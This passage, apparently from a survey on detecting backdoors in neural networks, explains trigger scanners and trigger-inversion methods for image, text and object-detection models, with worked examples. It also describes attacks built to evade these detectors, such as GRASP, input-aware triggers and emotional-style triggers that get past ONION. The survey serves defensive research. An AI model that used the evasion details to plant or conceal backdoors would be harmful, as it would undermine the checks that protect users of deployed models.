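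Liu and colleagues' own scanner, TrojDef, adds random noise instead, and the inspector can adjust the noise level. In its simplest form, it compares how often the two most common labels occur among the noisy copies. If six copies of an image produce one label three times, another twice and a third once, the difference between the top two shares is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, which suggests a clean image. If all six copies get the same label, the difference is 1, which suggests a trigger. Liu and colleagues prove that this difference separates triggered from clean inputs if the backdoor works perfectly, and they add a correction for real backdoors, which do not. At a false alarm rate of 1%, TrojDef missed fewer than 0.5% of triggered inputs in nearly all their experiments.

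### Deleting words from a text

In text, the simplest substitution is to delete a word. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, look for words that don't fit the sentence, on the assumption that an inserted trigger is often one of them. They measure fit by perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. The language model is GPT-2, a small public model that has nothing to do with the one under inspection. *MSDT* (2022) gives the suspicion score of word i as

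fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

where p₀ is the perplexity of the whole sentence and pᵢ is the perplexity without that word. Take the sentence "The film was cf wonderful", and suppose that its perplexity is 400. If deleting "cf" lowers the perplexity to 90, the word scores 310. If deleting "film" raises it to 520, "film" scores −120. ONION deletes every word that scores above a threshold and passes on the rest. The thresholds range from −100 to 0, so ONION can also delete words whose removal makes the sentence less natural, and an inspector has to tune the threshold on held-out text.

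Qi and colleagues tested ONION against five attacks on two kinds of text classifier, BiLSTM and BERT. Checking a 20-word sentence takes 21 runs of GPT-2 and no queries to the suspect model. But because ONION doesn't use the suspect model's outputs, it flags words that are unusual in the sentence, whether or not they affect the classification, and it can miss a trigger that reads naturally.

Some recent attacks get past ONION easily. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, a May 2026 paper on backdoors that respond to the emotional style of a text, reports tests of ONION against several attacks. On a dataset of news articles, one attack still succeeded 100% of the time after ONION had cleaned the inputs, and another succeeded between 98.25% and 100% of the time. A third attack's success rate fell to between 25.75% and 49.63%, depending on the model. Deleting single words does little against a trigger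 that consists of the style of the whole text.

A closer equivalent of the image test checks how a word affects the suspect model. *WeDef* (2022) describes inserting a candidate word into 100 clean texts and treating it as a trigger if the model misclassifies more than 90% of them. The inspector then deletes the word from the suspicious text and compares the labels before and after. For a text of 20 words, this takes 20 deletions, plus 100 queries for each word that looks suspicious. Running the insertion test on an entire vocabulary of 32,000 words would take 3.2 million queries.

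RAP is a counterpart to STRIP for text. According to *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022), it adds a specially constructed word that sharply lowers the model's confidence on clean texts but has little effect when a trigger is present. The scanner flags a text if the confidence barely changes.

### What the finding and testing steps need

The step that finds a suspicious region often needs more access than the step that tests it:

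| Method | How it finds the region | How it tests the region | Access to the suspect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEO | Covers random blocks | Pastes the block onto clean images | Labels |
| TRIM | Repaints one region at a time | Relies on the change of label | Labels |
| SentiNet | Heatmap from gradients | Pastes the region onto clean images, with a noise control | Weights |
| Februus | Heatmap from gradients | No test, repaints every input | Weights |
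| Blocking for vision transformers | Heatmap from gradients and attention | No test, covers part of every input | Weights |
| STRIP | No search | Blends the input with clean images | Output probabilities |
| TrojDef | No search | Adds random noise | Model outputs |
| ONION | Perplexity under GPT-2 | No test, deletes the words | None |

An inspector with partial access can combine these steps. For example, TRIM's regions could replace NEO's random blocks, and anyone with clean samples could add NEO's pasting step to TRIM to remove false alarms. Nobody has reported results for that combination.

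### Triggers that escape the test

Covering blocks works poorly when the trigger is spread over the whole image, as with a colour filter or a slight warping, because covering 1.6% of the image leaves nearly all of the trigger in place. Udeshi and colleagues list distributed triggers as NEO's particular weakness. TRIM reduced attack success from 88.21% to 2.03% against a trigger split into several separate pieces, since removing some of the pieces can be enough to disable the rest. But it ignores regions larger than a quarter of the image, and its main comparison used triggers of 3×3 pixels, so it remains largely untested on triggers that fill the image. Blending and noise are a better choice for triggers like these because they don't depend on the trigger's location, although they might destroy a faint trigger and so make a triggered input look clean.

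Other triggers work only on one class of object, called the source class. Suppose a sticker makes the network label cars as horses but has no effect on ships or birds. If the inspector pastes it onto clean samples from every class, few labels change, so the scanner doesn't flag it. NEO failed in this way at first, so Udeshi and colleagues changed it to paste only onto clean samples of the class the network predicts when the block is covered, in this case cars. NEO then detected 91% of such attacks on CIFAR-10. Their comparison lists STRIP as failing against source-specific triggers, probably because blending a car with a bird makes it less like a car. Februus only partly stopped an attack that worked on 50 of 170 people's faces, reducing its success rate from 97.95% to 15.24%.

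Input-aware attacks also make the pasting test unreliable. Abbasi and colleagues describe one in which a generator produces a new trigger for each image, and that trigger doesn't work on any other image. Covering the trigger may still restore the correct label, but pasting it onto clean samples doesn't show whether it is a trigger. Against TRIM, which doesn't use pasting, this kind of attack still succeeded 16.34% of the time, the highest rate in TRIM's tests.

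If an image contains two triggers, covering one may not change the model's output, because the other can still determine it. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge that TRIM can miss a weaker trigger for this reason, although it reduced attack success from 91.56% to 3.45% in their test with two triggers. A heatmap can show both triggers at once. When images contained two adversarial patches, SentiNet's heatmaps located both 97.4% of the time.

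The size of the block also matters. A block that is too small leaves part of the trigger visible, which is often enough to activate the backdoor, while one that is too large hides the object itself. When TRIM tested only regions up to 10% of the image, attacks on the larger photographs still succeeded 10.5% of the time. The rate fell to about 3% with a limit of 20% or 30%, and rose again to 10.6% with no limit. Subramanya and colleagues assumed they knew the trigger's approximate size, but an inspector usually doesn't. Trying blocks of 4×4, 8×8 and 16×16 pixels at every position on a 32×32 image takes 841 + 625 + 289 = 1,755 queries.

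Even when a scanner finds the trigger, replacing it may not restore the original label. In NEO's tests on stop signs with a yellow square, covering the square raised accuracy from 5.48% to 74.22%, but the model recognised 92.14% of the same signs when they had no trigger. Subramanya and colleagues found that covering part of every input lowered the accuracy of CaiT, another vision transformer they tested, by 11 percentage points on clean images.

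An attacker who knows which scanner is in use can train the backdoor to avoid it. To evade STRIP, the attacker would make triggered inputs produce the same entropy as clean ones. Gao and colleagues report that STRIP withstands this attack, but Udeshi and colleagues mark STRIP as failing against it. When Chou and colleagues tried to shrink the heatmap over an adversarial patch, the patch became less effective as the heatmap faded, which makes evasion harder but not impossible. Guo and colleagues observe that each backdoor defence targets a particular class of attacks and usually works well only under its own assumptions.

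### Why the test cannot clear a model in advance

All these methods scan individual inputs, so they can protect a system in use but cannot show that a model is safe to deploy. They can reveal a backdoor only when an input contains its trigger. If a scanner checks a million inputs without raising an alarm, the model may be clean, or it may have a backdoor that the attacker hasn't used yet.

A confirmed detection gives the inspector the pixels or words that changed the output. The inspector can then insert them into clean samples, measure the attack success rate, and show the result to the supplier. Without a triggered input, the inspector has to construct a candidate trigger from the model itself, which is the aim of trigger inversion.

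## Reconstructing the trigger with gradients

An inspector who has a model's weights can look for a trigger before anyone uses it. Neural Cleanse (Wang and colleagues) established the basic method of trigger inversion for image classifiers. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reports that most later methods still divide a trigger into a mask and its content, as Neural Cleanse does. They differ mainly in what they assume about the trigger and how they use computing time.

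### How Neural Cleanse searches

Neural Cleanse treats each label in turn as the attacker's possible target. For a label y, it looks for the mask m and the trigger content t that minimise

loss(y, f((1 − m)·x + m·t)) + λ·|m|

over the clean samples x. Here f is the classifier, and |m| is the size of the mask. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to y. It is about 3.9 when that probability is 0.02 and about 0.01 when it is 0.99. The second term penalises large masks, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

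The search for one label goes as follows:

1. Apply the current m and t to a batch of clean samples and compute the objective.
2. Compute the gradient for every entry of m and t, and move each entry a small step in the direction that lowers the objective.
3. Adjust λ so that more than 99% of the altered samples still receive label y.
4. Repeat until the result settles, then record the size of the mask.

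The third step matters because a badly chosen λ can spoil the result. Suppose one candidate has a mask of size 16 and a loss of 0.05, and another has a mask of size 60 and a loss of 0.01. With λ = 0.01, the totals are 0.21 and 0.61, so the small mask wins, but with λ = 0.0005, they are 0.058 and 0.04, so the large mask wins. In *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2020) found that unless they chose λ carefully on CIFAR-10, they got either a small mask that flipped too few images or a large, scattered pattern unrelated to the real trigger.

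### The outlier test

The search returns a mask for every label, because a large enough alteration can push images into any class. The inspector then has to decide whether any of the masks is abnormally small. Take a classifier with ten labels and these illustrative mask sizes:

100, 96, 104, 92, 108, 98, 102, 95, 105, 20

The median is 99. The distances from it are 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 1, 3, 4, 6 and 79, and their median, called the median absolute deviation, is 4.5. Multiplying this by 1.4826 gives about 6.67 and makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. A label's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by this scaled deviation. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. The last label's index is 79 ÷ 6.67, or about 11.8, so Neural Cleanse flags it. The label with a mask of 92 has an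 index of only about 1.

Using an ordinary standard deviation would make the same label look much less unusual. The ten sizes have a mean of 92 and a standard deviation of about 24, which is that large mostly because of the 20 itself, so the label would be only 2.9 standard deviations from the mean.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, all six backdoored models had a label with an index above 3, and no label in the matching clean models exceeded 2. The test was less precise at identifying which labels had backdoors. In a network that recognises 1,283 people, it flagged the right label and 23 others. Some false alarms are likely with so many labels, since about 2.3% of a normal distribution lies more than two standard deviations below the mean, which would be 29 labels here. But the test flagged no labels in the clean version of the network, so chance may not fully explain the false alarms.

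The recovered trigger works, but it may not look like the attacker's:

| Backdoored model | Size of the attacker's trigger | Size of the recovered mask |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.00 |
| German traffic signs | 16 | 14.71 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.79 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171.11 |
| Faces, 2,622 people, square trigger | 3,481 | 311.24 |
| Faces, 2,622 people, watermark trigger | 3,598 | 574.24 |

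In the first four models, where the attacker had poisoned the training data, the recovered trigger appeared in the same place as the original. The last two had a different kind of backdoor, with a trigger the attacker designed to excite particular neurons, and the search found a much smaller pattern in a different part of the image. All six recovered triggers still worked more than 97.5% of the time. An inspector can therefore show the supplier a working trigger, but the attacker's own trigger may be different.

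### When the trigger does not fit the assumptions

The outlier test works only if the attacker's trigger is small compared with the masks for clean labels. Wang and colleagues enlarged a white square on 32×32 images of traffic signs, and its mask stopped standing out once the square exceeded 14×14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. The limit was 39% of the image for the network with 1,283 faces and 18% for the one with ten digits. They explain that with more labels, pushing every image into a clean class takes a larger change. The trigger's shape made little difference, as the test also caught squares of random colours, triangles and checkerboards.

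The outlier test also requires most labels to be clean, because the median has to describe clean labels. Suppose five labels in the ten-label example had backdoors with masks of size 20, and the other five had masks of 96, 98, 100, 104 and 108. The median would fall to 58 and the scaled deviation would rise to about 56, so each backdoored label would have an index of only 0.7. Real mask sizes vary more, and the test worked only with backdoors in up to three of ten digits, or about eight of 43 traffic signs. The search still recovered the triggers beyond those limits, so an inspector who looks at the recovered patterns may notice backdoors that the test misses.

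If several triggers lead to the same label, one search probably finds only one of them. Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions, all with the same target label. They needed three rounds of finding a trigger and retraining the model to ignore it before the success rate of all nine fell below 5%.

Source-specific triggers violate another assumption of Neural Cleanse, that a trigger flips samples from every other class to the target. A defender can instead run a separate search for each pair of source and target labels, using clean samples from the source class alone. This worked on digits, but it requires many more searches. In the network with 1,283 faces, a single search took 14.6 seconds on average, so searching for every target took 5.2 hours. At the same speed, searching every pair would take about 278 days.

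### Choosing which label to search next

Wang and colleagues had already proposed a shortcut for models with many labels. They stop all the searches early, continue with the 100 labels whose masks are smallest, and add 100 random labels to estimate the normal range. This reduced the time for the face network from 5.2 hours to 1.3. But the true target's mask may not be among the smallest early on. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) shows a backdoored model with 14 labels in which the target's mask was still larger than most after ten steps. A scanner that kept only the five labels with the smallest masks at that point discarded the target.

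Their scanner, K-Arm, never discards a label for a slow start. Its name comes from the multi-armed bandit, the problem of a gambler who must decide which of several slot machines to play next. Each "arm" is one search, either for a trigger that works on all classes or for a trigger that works on one source class. A model with N labels has N + N × (N − 1) arms, which is N². K-Arm runs every arm for two rounds, where a round ends when the search finds a smaller mask that still flips at least 99% of the samples. After that, it picks a random arm 30% of the time. Otherwise it picks the arm with the highest score:

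score = (first mask size − current mask size) ÷ time spent + 100,000 ÷ current mask size

Suppose one arm's mask has shrunk from 3,000 to 1,000 in ten seconds, and another's from 900 to 800. The first scores 200 + 100 = 300 and the second scores 10 + 125 = 135. K-Arm continues with the first because its mask is shrinking faster, even though it is still larger. As progress slows, the second term becomes the larger part of the score, and K-Arm favours the arms with the smallest masks. It reports a backdoor if the smallest final mask is below a fixed size, which was 300 for the models from the TrojAI programme. The inspector therefore has to choose a threshold that suits the images, whereas Neural Cleanse compares labels within one model.

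In a sample of backdoored TrojAI models, the true target had the smallest mask in 60% to 70% of cases after the first two rounds and in about 90% by the end.

Two additions made K-Arm practical for larger models. The first is a quick check of clean samples that removes unpromising arms before the search starts. Poisoned training images carry the attacker's label but still contain ordinary features of their original classes, so a backdoored model tends to rank the target label unusually high even on clean images. On models from TrojAI's second to fourth rounds, this check cut the average scan time from 1,773 seconds to 138, while accuracy fell only from 79% to 78%. The second addition compares how easily each class in a pair can be turned into the other. If two traffic signs look alike, a small patch can turn either into the other, but a backdoor from sign A to sign B doesn't make it easy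 to turn B into A. Searching in both directions raised accuracy to 89% and the average time to 278 seconds.

Reese and colleagues report that K-Arm takes 62% to 99% less time than Neural Cleanse and ABS, a scanner that starts from suspicious neurons. The difference depends on the number of labels. In the first TrojAI round, where models had five labels, Shen and colleagues measured 276 seconds for K-Arm, 624 for Neural Cleanse and 543 for ABS, so K-Arm took 49% to 56% less time. On models with 1,000 labels and triggers that work on every class, Neural Cleanse took about 61 hours and K-Arm took under four minutes.

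K-Arm still searches for small triggers, and Shen and colleagues leave colour filters and other large triggers outside its scope. They also tested an attacker who tries to defeat the preliminary check by training the model to rank the target label low on clean images. At one strength of this attack, K-Arm's accuracy fell from 100% to 40%, but the model's own accuracy fell from 80.0% to 65.5%, which a buyer would probably notice.

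### Fixing the size and measuring the effect

Xiang and colleagues measure what share of the samples a small square can flip, whereas Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest change that can flip nearly all of them. Their search doesn't have to find a mask or balance two goals, so it doesn't need λ.

For each pair of source and target labels, they place a square at a fixed position and use gradients to optimise only the pixels inside it. They repeat this for several widths, from 8% to 22% of the image's width, or 3×3 to 7×7 pixels on a 32×32 image. They measure the share of source images that each square flips to the target label, then average these shares across the widths. Suppose the five squares for "cat" to "dog" flip 70%, 85%, 95%, 98% and 100% of the cats, an average of about 90%. If the squares for every other pair average 35% or less, "cat" to "dog" is almost certainly a backdoor. The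 model's score is the highest average among all pairs.

Xiang and colleagues tested this on nine attacks, each with a single source class and an object that might plausibly appear in the scene, such as a tennis ball next to a chihuahua. Any threshold between 0.6 and 0.8 separated all nine backdoored models from their clean counterparts, and the highest-scoring pair of classes was always the one the attacker had chosen. Neural Cleanse detected two of the nine. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because they ran Neural Cleanse in its original form, which is meant for triggers that work on every class, instead of running it on each pair of classes.

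The test relies on part of a trigger being enough to activate the backdoor, since the square may be smaller than the attacker's object. With only the central 36% of the trigger, attacks succeeded between 20.7% and 73.2% of the time. The trigger must also work anywhere in the image, which it does if the attacker varied its position during training. Xiang and colleagues trained one model with a butterfly always in the bottom left corner, and the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time there but only 4.1% of the time at random positions. They didn't run their detector on that model, and it might well have missed the backdoor with the square in the top left corner, where they usually put it. They argue that an attacker would avoid a fixed position because it makes the attack fragile, which is convincing for stickers in the street but less so for an attacker who edits digital images.

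Too few clean samples can cause false alarms, because a small square can easily change how even a clean model classifies a handful of images. In one experiment, the gap between the backdoored and the clean model was clear with more than ten images per class and began to narrow with fewer.

*Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) describes a test for faint triggers spread over the whole image, for which a small square is the wrong shape. The test looks for the weakest change v that, when added to every image of the source class, makes the model classify most of them as the target class. An unusually weak v for one pair of classes suggests a backdoor. An inspector who knows nothing about the trigger would need to run both tests.

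### Triggers that are not patches

Colour filters and warping alter nearly every pixel, and by different amounts in different images, so no small mask or single pattern can describe them. Two later methods look for the trigger somewhere other than in the pixels.

FeatureRE searches the activations of an inner layer. Inputs that carry an ordinary patch form a hyperplane, a flat slice through the space of possible pictures. In the nine-pixel picture with a white corner, that space has nine dimensions, and every triggered input has the value 100 in the corner and any values in the other eight pixels. FeatureRE is based on the observation that other kinds of triggers also form hyperplanes, but in the space of activations, at right angles to the directions that represent ordinary features. It therefore looks for an input change that brings the activations onto such a hyperplane. Reese and colleagues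 report a detection accuracy of 93% in tests that included both patches and warping. An attacker could undermine the method by making triggered inputs use the same activations as ordinary ones, because the search depends on the two being separate.

UNICORN keeps the idea of substitution but lets the search choose the space in which it happens. If φ translates an image into another representation and φ⁻¹ translates it back, the triggered image is

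x' = φ⁻¹((1 − m)·φ(x) + m·t)

In a picture with only two pixels, φ could convert the pixel values into their average and their difference. Pixels of 20 and 60 have an average of 40 and a difference of 40. If the trigger replaces the difference with 10, the pixels become 35 and 45. The same trigger changes pixels of 70 and 90 to 75 and 85. The first pixel rises by 15 in one picture and by 5 in the other, so no fixed patch could produce both changes, but in the new representation the trigger only replaces one number. UNICORN optimises φ, m and t together. It also searches for a trigger that acts through a separate set of activations.

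Reese and colleagues report that the triggers UNICORN recovered succeeded 95.60% of the time on average across eight kinds of attack. A search with so much freedom can also find effective changes in a clean model, so this success rate doesn't measure how well UNICORN tells backdoored models from clean ones. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025) reports a later comparison in which UNICORN classified 82.9% of models correctly when the trigger was a simple patch on CIFAR-10 images, and 65.3% when the trigger warped the image.

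### Object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and labels it. A trigger can change a label, as in a classifier, but it can also make an object disappear, create an object that isn't there or move a box. The inspector has to consider which object the attacker wants to affect, where the trigger might be and what it makes the model report. Reese and colleagues estimate that existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse took about 50 hours per model in TrojAI's tenth round, when the time limit was ten minutes.

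*ODSCAN*, by Cheng, Shen and colleagues, narrows the search by using the boxes that a detector normally hides. One common detector produces 8,732 candidate boxes for every image, then filters out those with low confidence and those that duplicate a better box. On a standard collection of photographs, about eight remain. When a trigger appears to move a box, the model has actually relabelled the original box as background and a hidden box nearby as an object. The inspector can therefore treat the movement as two wrong labels and search for a trigger that causes them.

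ODSCAN first uses the clean samples to pick a few likely pairs of source and target classes. It places candidate triggers only near existing objects, because a distant patch rarely has a consistent effect. It first optimizes the trigger to push all nearby boxes towards the target class, then after a few steps concentrates on the boxes that respond most. It also restricts the trigger to a polygon whose corners the search can adjust, which helps against attackers who train the model to ignore inexact copies of the trigger.

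In TrojAI's thirteenth round, ODSCAN had a ROC-AUC of 0.926, against 0.763 for the next best entry, and took 430.8 seconds per scan on average. It needs the model's weights and about 20 clean images per class, and it assumes that the trigger is a small patch. Cheng and colleagues consider this reasonable because object detectors are mostly used on physical scenes, where an attacker can attach a sticker but can't easily apply a filter. The assumption is weaker for detectors that process uploaded images.

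### When the search finds something other than a trigger

The search may find an adversarial perturbation even in a clean model. This is a change to the input, often meaningless to a person, that fools a network by exploiting how it happens to separate its classes. A 224×224-pixel photograph with three colour channels has 150,528 numbers that the search can adjust, so gradient descent has many ways to find such a change.

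A more exhaustive search can therefore make a scanner less accurate. Shen and colleagues found that K-Arm was more accurate than Neural Cleanse, even though Neural Cleanse searches every label to the end. They think this is partly because an exhaustive search finds many small, effective patterns for clean labels. Mirzaei and colleagues point out that the problem is worse if the attacker also trained the model to resist adversarial perturbations, because the search may then find a pattern that fools a clean model more easily than the backdoored one.

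Gradients can also lead the search away from a real trigger. Inversion works partly because a backdoored model's output usually changes slowly around triggered inputs, so a nearly correct trigger already has some effect and the gradient points towards the rest. Reese and colleagues describe an attack called GRASP that trains the model so that its output changes sharply around these inputs. A nearly correct trigger then has little effect, and the gradient doesn't indicate that the search is close. In experiments, GRASP evaded gradient-based detection without making the backdoor less effective.

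### Searching without clean samples

In *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) use a measure that doesn't depend on mask size. With one clean image per class, they compute a single change that makes the network misclassify all the images outside a class, and then a separate change for each image that pushes it into that class. The two kinds of change should affect a clean network in different ways, but in a backdoored one both should use the shortcut the attacker created. The detector compares the activations the changes produce in one of the last layers, and strong similarity for one label suggests a backdoor. A second version, which needs no images, starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to maximise the responses of hidden neurons. In a backdoored network, this can make the trigger appear. The researchers report an average ROC-AUC of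 0.99 for both versions.

DISTIL, by Mirzaei and colleagues, goes further in keeping the search away from adversarial perturbations. It uses a diffusion model, an image generator that starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a picture remains. At each of 50 steps, the suspect classifier's gradient moves the picture towards the target label and away from the source label. Because the generator has learned to produce realistic images, it is less likely than a search over raw pixels to end in meaningless noise. DISTIL also adds random noise to the classifier's input at each step, which disrupts fragile adversarial patterns but should not disable a trigger that the classifier has learned thoroughly.

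DISTIL accepts a picture as a candidate once the classifier gives the target label a probability of, for instance, at least 0.95. It then adds the picture to images of the source class and subtracts the average probability of the source label from that of the target label. If the target averages 0.90 and the source 0.05, that pair of classes scores 0.85. The model's score is the highest among all pairs. Scoring uses held-out images, so only the search for the trigger needs no data.

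Using the diffusion model instead of searching directly on pixels raised accuracy on six TrojAI rounds from 57.4–74.5% to 81.8–86.0%, with clean data available in both cases. Adding noise raised accuracy by one to four percentage points. The default settings came from experiments on TrojAI training models, and accuracy fell by two to seven points when the settings were fixed in advance. An inspector without reference models should expect accuracy closer to the fixed-settings results.

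On BackdoorBench, a public collection of attacked models, DISTIL classified 88.5% of models correctly on average and did well even against triggers that differ from image to image. On TrojAI models, whose triggers are mostly patches, K-Arm did better in three of the six rounds, including the first (90.0% to 82.9%). Knowing the general form of the trigger can therefore help more than a more flexible search. On object detectors, DISTIL reached only 63.7%. This was the best result in a comparison that did not include ODSCAN, which had a ROC-AUC of 0.951 in the same TrojAI round.

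### What the search requires

All of these methods need gradients, and most also need clean samples. The number of searches grows with the number of labels, or with its square if the trigger might work on only one source class. For a classifier of 43 traffic signs, the demands compare as follows:

| Method | Clean samples | Searches for 43 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, all source classes together | Training images or a sample of test images | 43 |
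| Neural Cleanse, each pair | The same, from the source class | 1,806 |
| K-Arm | Fewer than 20 per class | Up to 1,849, most of them cut short |
| Fixed squares of Xiang and colleagues | 9 to 200 per class in their tests | 9,030, with five sizes of square |
| DISTIL | Held-out images, for scoring only | 1,806, or 43 in a faster version |

The faster version of DISTIL pairs each target class only with the source class that the network treats as least similar to it, on the theory that a change able to move inputs between such dissimilar classes must be exploiting a backdoor. This shortcut lowered accuracy by two to six percentage points in most TrojAI rounds.

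An inspector who has the weights but little time could start with K-Arm if a small patch is the main concern, and add DISTIL or UNICORN if the trigger might be a filter or warping effect. Language models need different techniques, and an inspector who sees only outputs has to replace each gradient with many queries.

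## Searching for a trigger with queries alone

An inspector without the weights can still look for a trigger before deployment by altering inputs and observing how the output changes. The main obstacle is the number of queries this takes. Researchers have found several ways to reduce it, but most require the inspector to have something else, such as clean samples, reference models or a good guess at the trigger's form.

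### What the missing gradients cost

Suppose an inspector runs Neural Cleanse's search on colour images of 32×32 pixels. The trigger pattern has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers and the mask has 32 × 32 = 1,024, which makes 4,096 unknowns. An inspector who has the weights can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to all 4,096 in one backward pass.

The simplest substitute is finite differences. The inspector queries the model with the current candidate trigger, changes one unknown slightly and queries again. If raising a pixel by 0.01 lowers the loss from 3.90 to 3.88, the slope for that pixel is −0.02 ÷ 0.01 = −2. A single step takes 4,097 queries per image, one for the starting point and one for each of the 4,096 unknowns.

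A trigger has to work on many images, so each step of the search uses a batch. A step on a batch of 32 takes 131,104 queries, and 1,000 steps for each of ten labels would take about 1.3 billion. A 224×224 photograph has 200,704 unknowns, so each step would take about 49 times as many queries.

### Estimating gradients from random changes

*Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2021) introduces B3D, which changes all the unknowns at once and works out which changes tended to lower the loss. B3D minimises the same loss as Neural Cleanse, so it needs output probabilities to compute it.

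For each pixel, B3D keeps a probability g that the trigger covers it. At each step it draws 50 random masks, in which each pixel's entry m is 1 with probability g and 0 otherwise, and records the loss for each mask. The estimated slope for a pixel is the average of

loss × 2(m − g)

Suppose g is 0.5, and the loss is 1.0 when the trigger covers the pixel and 3.0 when it doesn't. The two terms are 1.0 × 2 × 0.5 = 1 and 3.0 × 2 × (−0.5) = −3, and their average, −1, is the estimated slope. The loss falls as g rises, so B3D raises g. In a real search the other pixels change at the same time, so any single sample is unreliable. Averaging over 50 samples reduces the error. Another 50 samples, with random noise added to the colours, give the slopes for the pattern.

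A step therefore takes 100 queries per image instead of 4,097. Dong and colleagues found that anything from 20 to 100 samples worked about equally well. They run each search until it converges and don't report the total number of queries. A search of 1,000 steps with batches of 32 images would take 3.2 million queries per label.

Using only queries, B3D correctly classified 97.5% of 200 CIFAR-10 models as clean or backdoored, compared with about 95.0% for Neural Cleanse, which had full access to the weights. The difference comes from the 50 clean models, where Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged eight and B3D two. Neural Cleanse allows fractional mask values, so it sometimes finds a faint mask that covers a large area but has a small total, which can cause a false alarm. This is less likely with B3D because its masks are almost entirely zeros and ones. On backdoored models, gradients still gave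 the better search, as Neural Cleanse found smaller masks. For triggers of 3×3 pixels, the recovered masks had an average size of 2.3 with Neural Cleanse and 3.5 with B3D.

B3D used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, far more than many inspectors have. A variant, B3D-SS, replaces them with 1,000 synthetic images and was also right 97.5% of the time. It starts from random noise and uses queries to adjust the images until the model assigns 100 of them to each class. The classes need to be balanced because if the model classified most of the images as cats, a tiny trigger would be enough to change the rest, and "cat" would look like a backdoored label. Random noise did not work for larger photographs, so Dong and colleagues used pictures from an image generator instead.

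An inspector who finds a backdoor in this way cannot retrain the model, but can use the recovered trigger to screen inputs. Dong and colleagues add the trigger to each incoming image and compare the model's predictions before and after. The prediction changes sharply for a clean image but little for one that already contains the trigger, because the model already gives that image the target label. On traffic signs, this check had a ROC-AUC of 0.995, compared with 0.494 for STRIP.

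Chen and colleagues' DeepInspect trains one generator network instead of running a separate search for every label. The generator receives a target label and some random numbers and produces a trigger for that label. Training rewards triggers that make the scanned model output the target label and penalises those above a size limit. DeepInspect then flags any label whose trigger is much smaller than the median. This test separated the backdoored models from the clean ones on all five benchmarks, including two face-recognition tasks with 2,622 labels.

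DeepInspect as described needs the suspect model's gradients, but an inspector could try to estimate them by random sampling. The inspector already has the generator's gradients, so only the suspect model's gradient with respect to the altered image has to be estimated. That gradient has 3,072 values for a 32×32 color image, and noise in the estimate might make the generator hard to train.

### Searching when the model returns only labels

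Labels alone are harder to work with, because a small change to an image usually leaves the label as it was. AEVA, by Guo, Li and Liu, gets around this by starting from images that are about to change class. To test one label as a possible target, it goes through these steps:

1. Take a clean image from another class and blend it with a clean image from the target class. Find the mixture at which the label is about to switch, by repeatedly halving the range of possible mixtures.
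2. Apply 200 small random changes to the blended image, one at a time. Count +1 if the model returns the target label and −1 if it doesn't.
3. Average the random changes, weighted by these signs. The result points roughly in the direction that makes the target label more likely.
4. Use such estimates to find a small change that pushes the image into the target class.
5. Scale this change so that its values add up to 1, and record the largest value, called the peak.

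A backdoored model responds unusually strongly to the pixels where the trigger goes, so the change for a backdoored label tends to concentrate there and have a high peak, while the change for a clean label is usually more spread out. AEVA scores each label by adding up the highest peak from each source class, and flags labels with unusually high scores. Guo, Li and Liu prove that the change concentrates like this for two simple types of model as the number of poisoned training examples grows without limit, but the evidence for deep networks is experimental.

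The peak from a single image is unreliable. In one backdoored network, about 47% of the peaks for the backdoored label were within the range for clean labels. If the peaks from different images are independent, the chance that six of them all fall in that range is 0.47⁶, or about 1%.

With 40 images from each of the nine other CIFAR-10 classes, one round of gradient estimates for one label takes 9 × 40 × 200 = 72,000 queries. For all ten labels it takes 720,000, not counting the queries for blending. The search needs several such rounds, and Guo, Li and Liu don't give a total. They also chose AEVA's alarm threshold using a separate set of clean and backdoored models, and an inspector may not have such models.

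AEVA works best on small triggers. On 64×64 images, it became unreliable once the trigger reached 14×14 pixels, about 5% of the image. An attacker can also plant several triggers for the same label, which spreads the change over more places. AEVA's accuracy was 81.7% with two triggers and 48.3% with three. Summing the five largest values instead of using only the peak raised these figures to 93.3% and 88.3%.

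### Describing the trigger with fewer numbers

A search also needs fewer queries if the inspector knows roughly what the trigger looks like. The pixels of a typical sticker form one connected shape, so Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a trigger as a single-colour polygon with a location, shape, size and rotation. This leaves a handful of settings to search instead of 4,096 unknowns. The scanner tries different settings on clean images and flags the model if its predictions lean heavily towards one class.

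If no polygon has this effect, the scanner tries five Instagram-style colour filters on each class. For a model with 25 classes and 20 clean images per class, trying every filter takes only 25 × 20 × 5 = 2,500 queries, because each response also shows which class the filter leads to. The scanner tries polygons first because they sometimes set off a filter backdoor, while filters don't set off polygon backdoors.

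The method had a ROC-AUC of 0.93 on TrojAI models, but Zhang and colleagues knew the set of possible filters in advance. A filter outside that set could escape detection.

### DeBackdoor's search over trigger templates

Popovic and colleagues extend this approach to more types of trigger. Their scanner, DeBackdoor, uses a template for each family of triggers, defined by the quantities that can vary. The patch template has a location, size and pattern. The blending template has a pattern that covers the whole image and a strength for each pixel. The warping template has a grid of between 3×3 and 6×6 control points, each with a horizontal and a vertical shift, so a search has only 18 to 72 numbers to find. A tighter limit on the blending template suits it to triggers of faint noise.

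#### Why the search needs a smoother score

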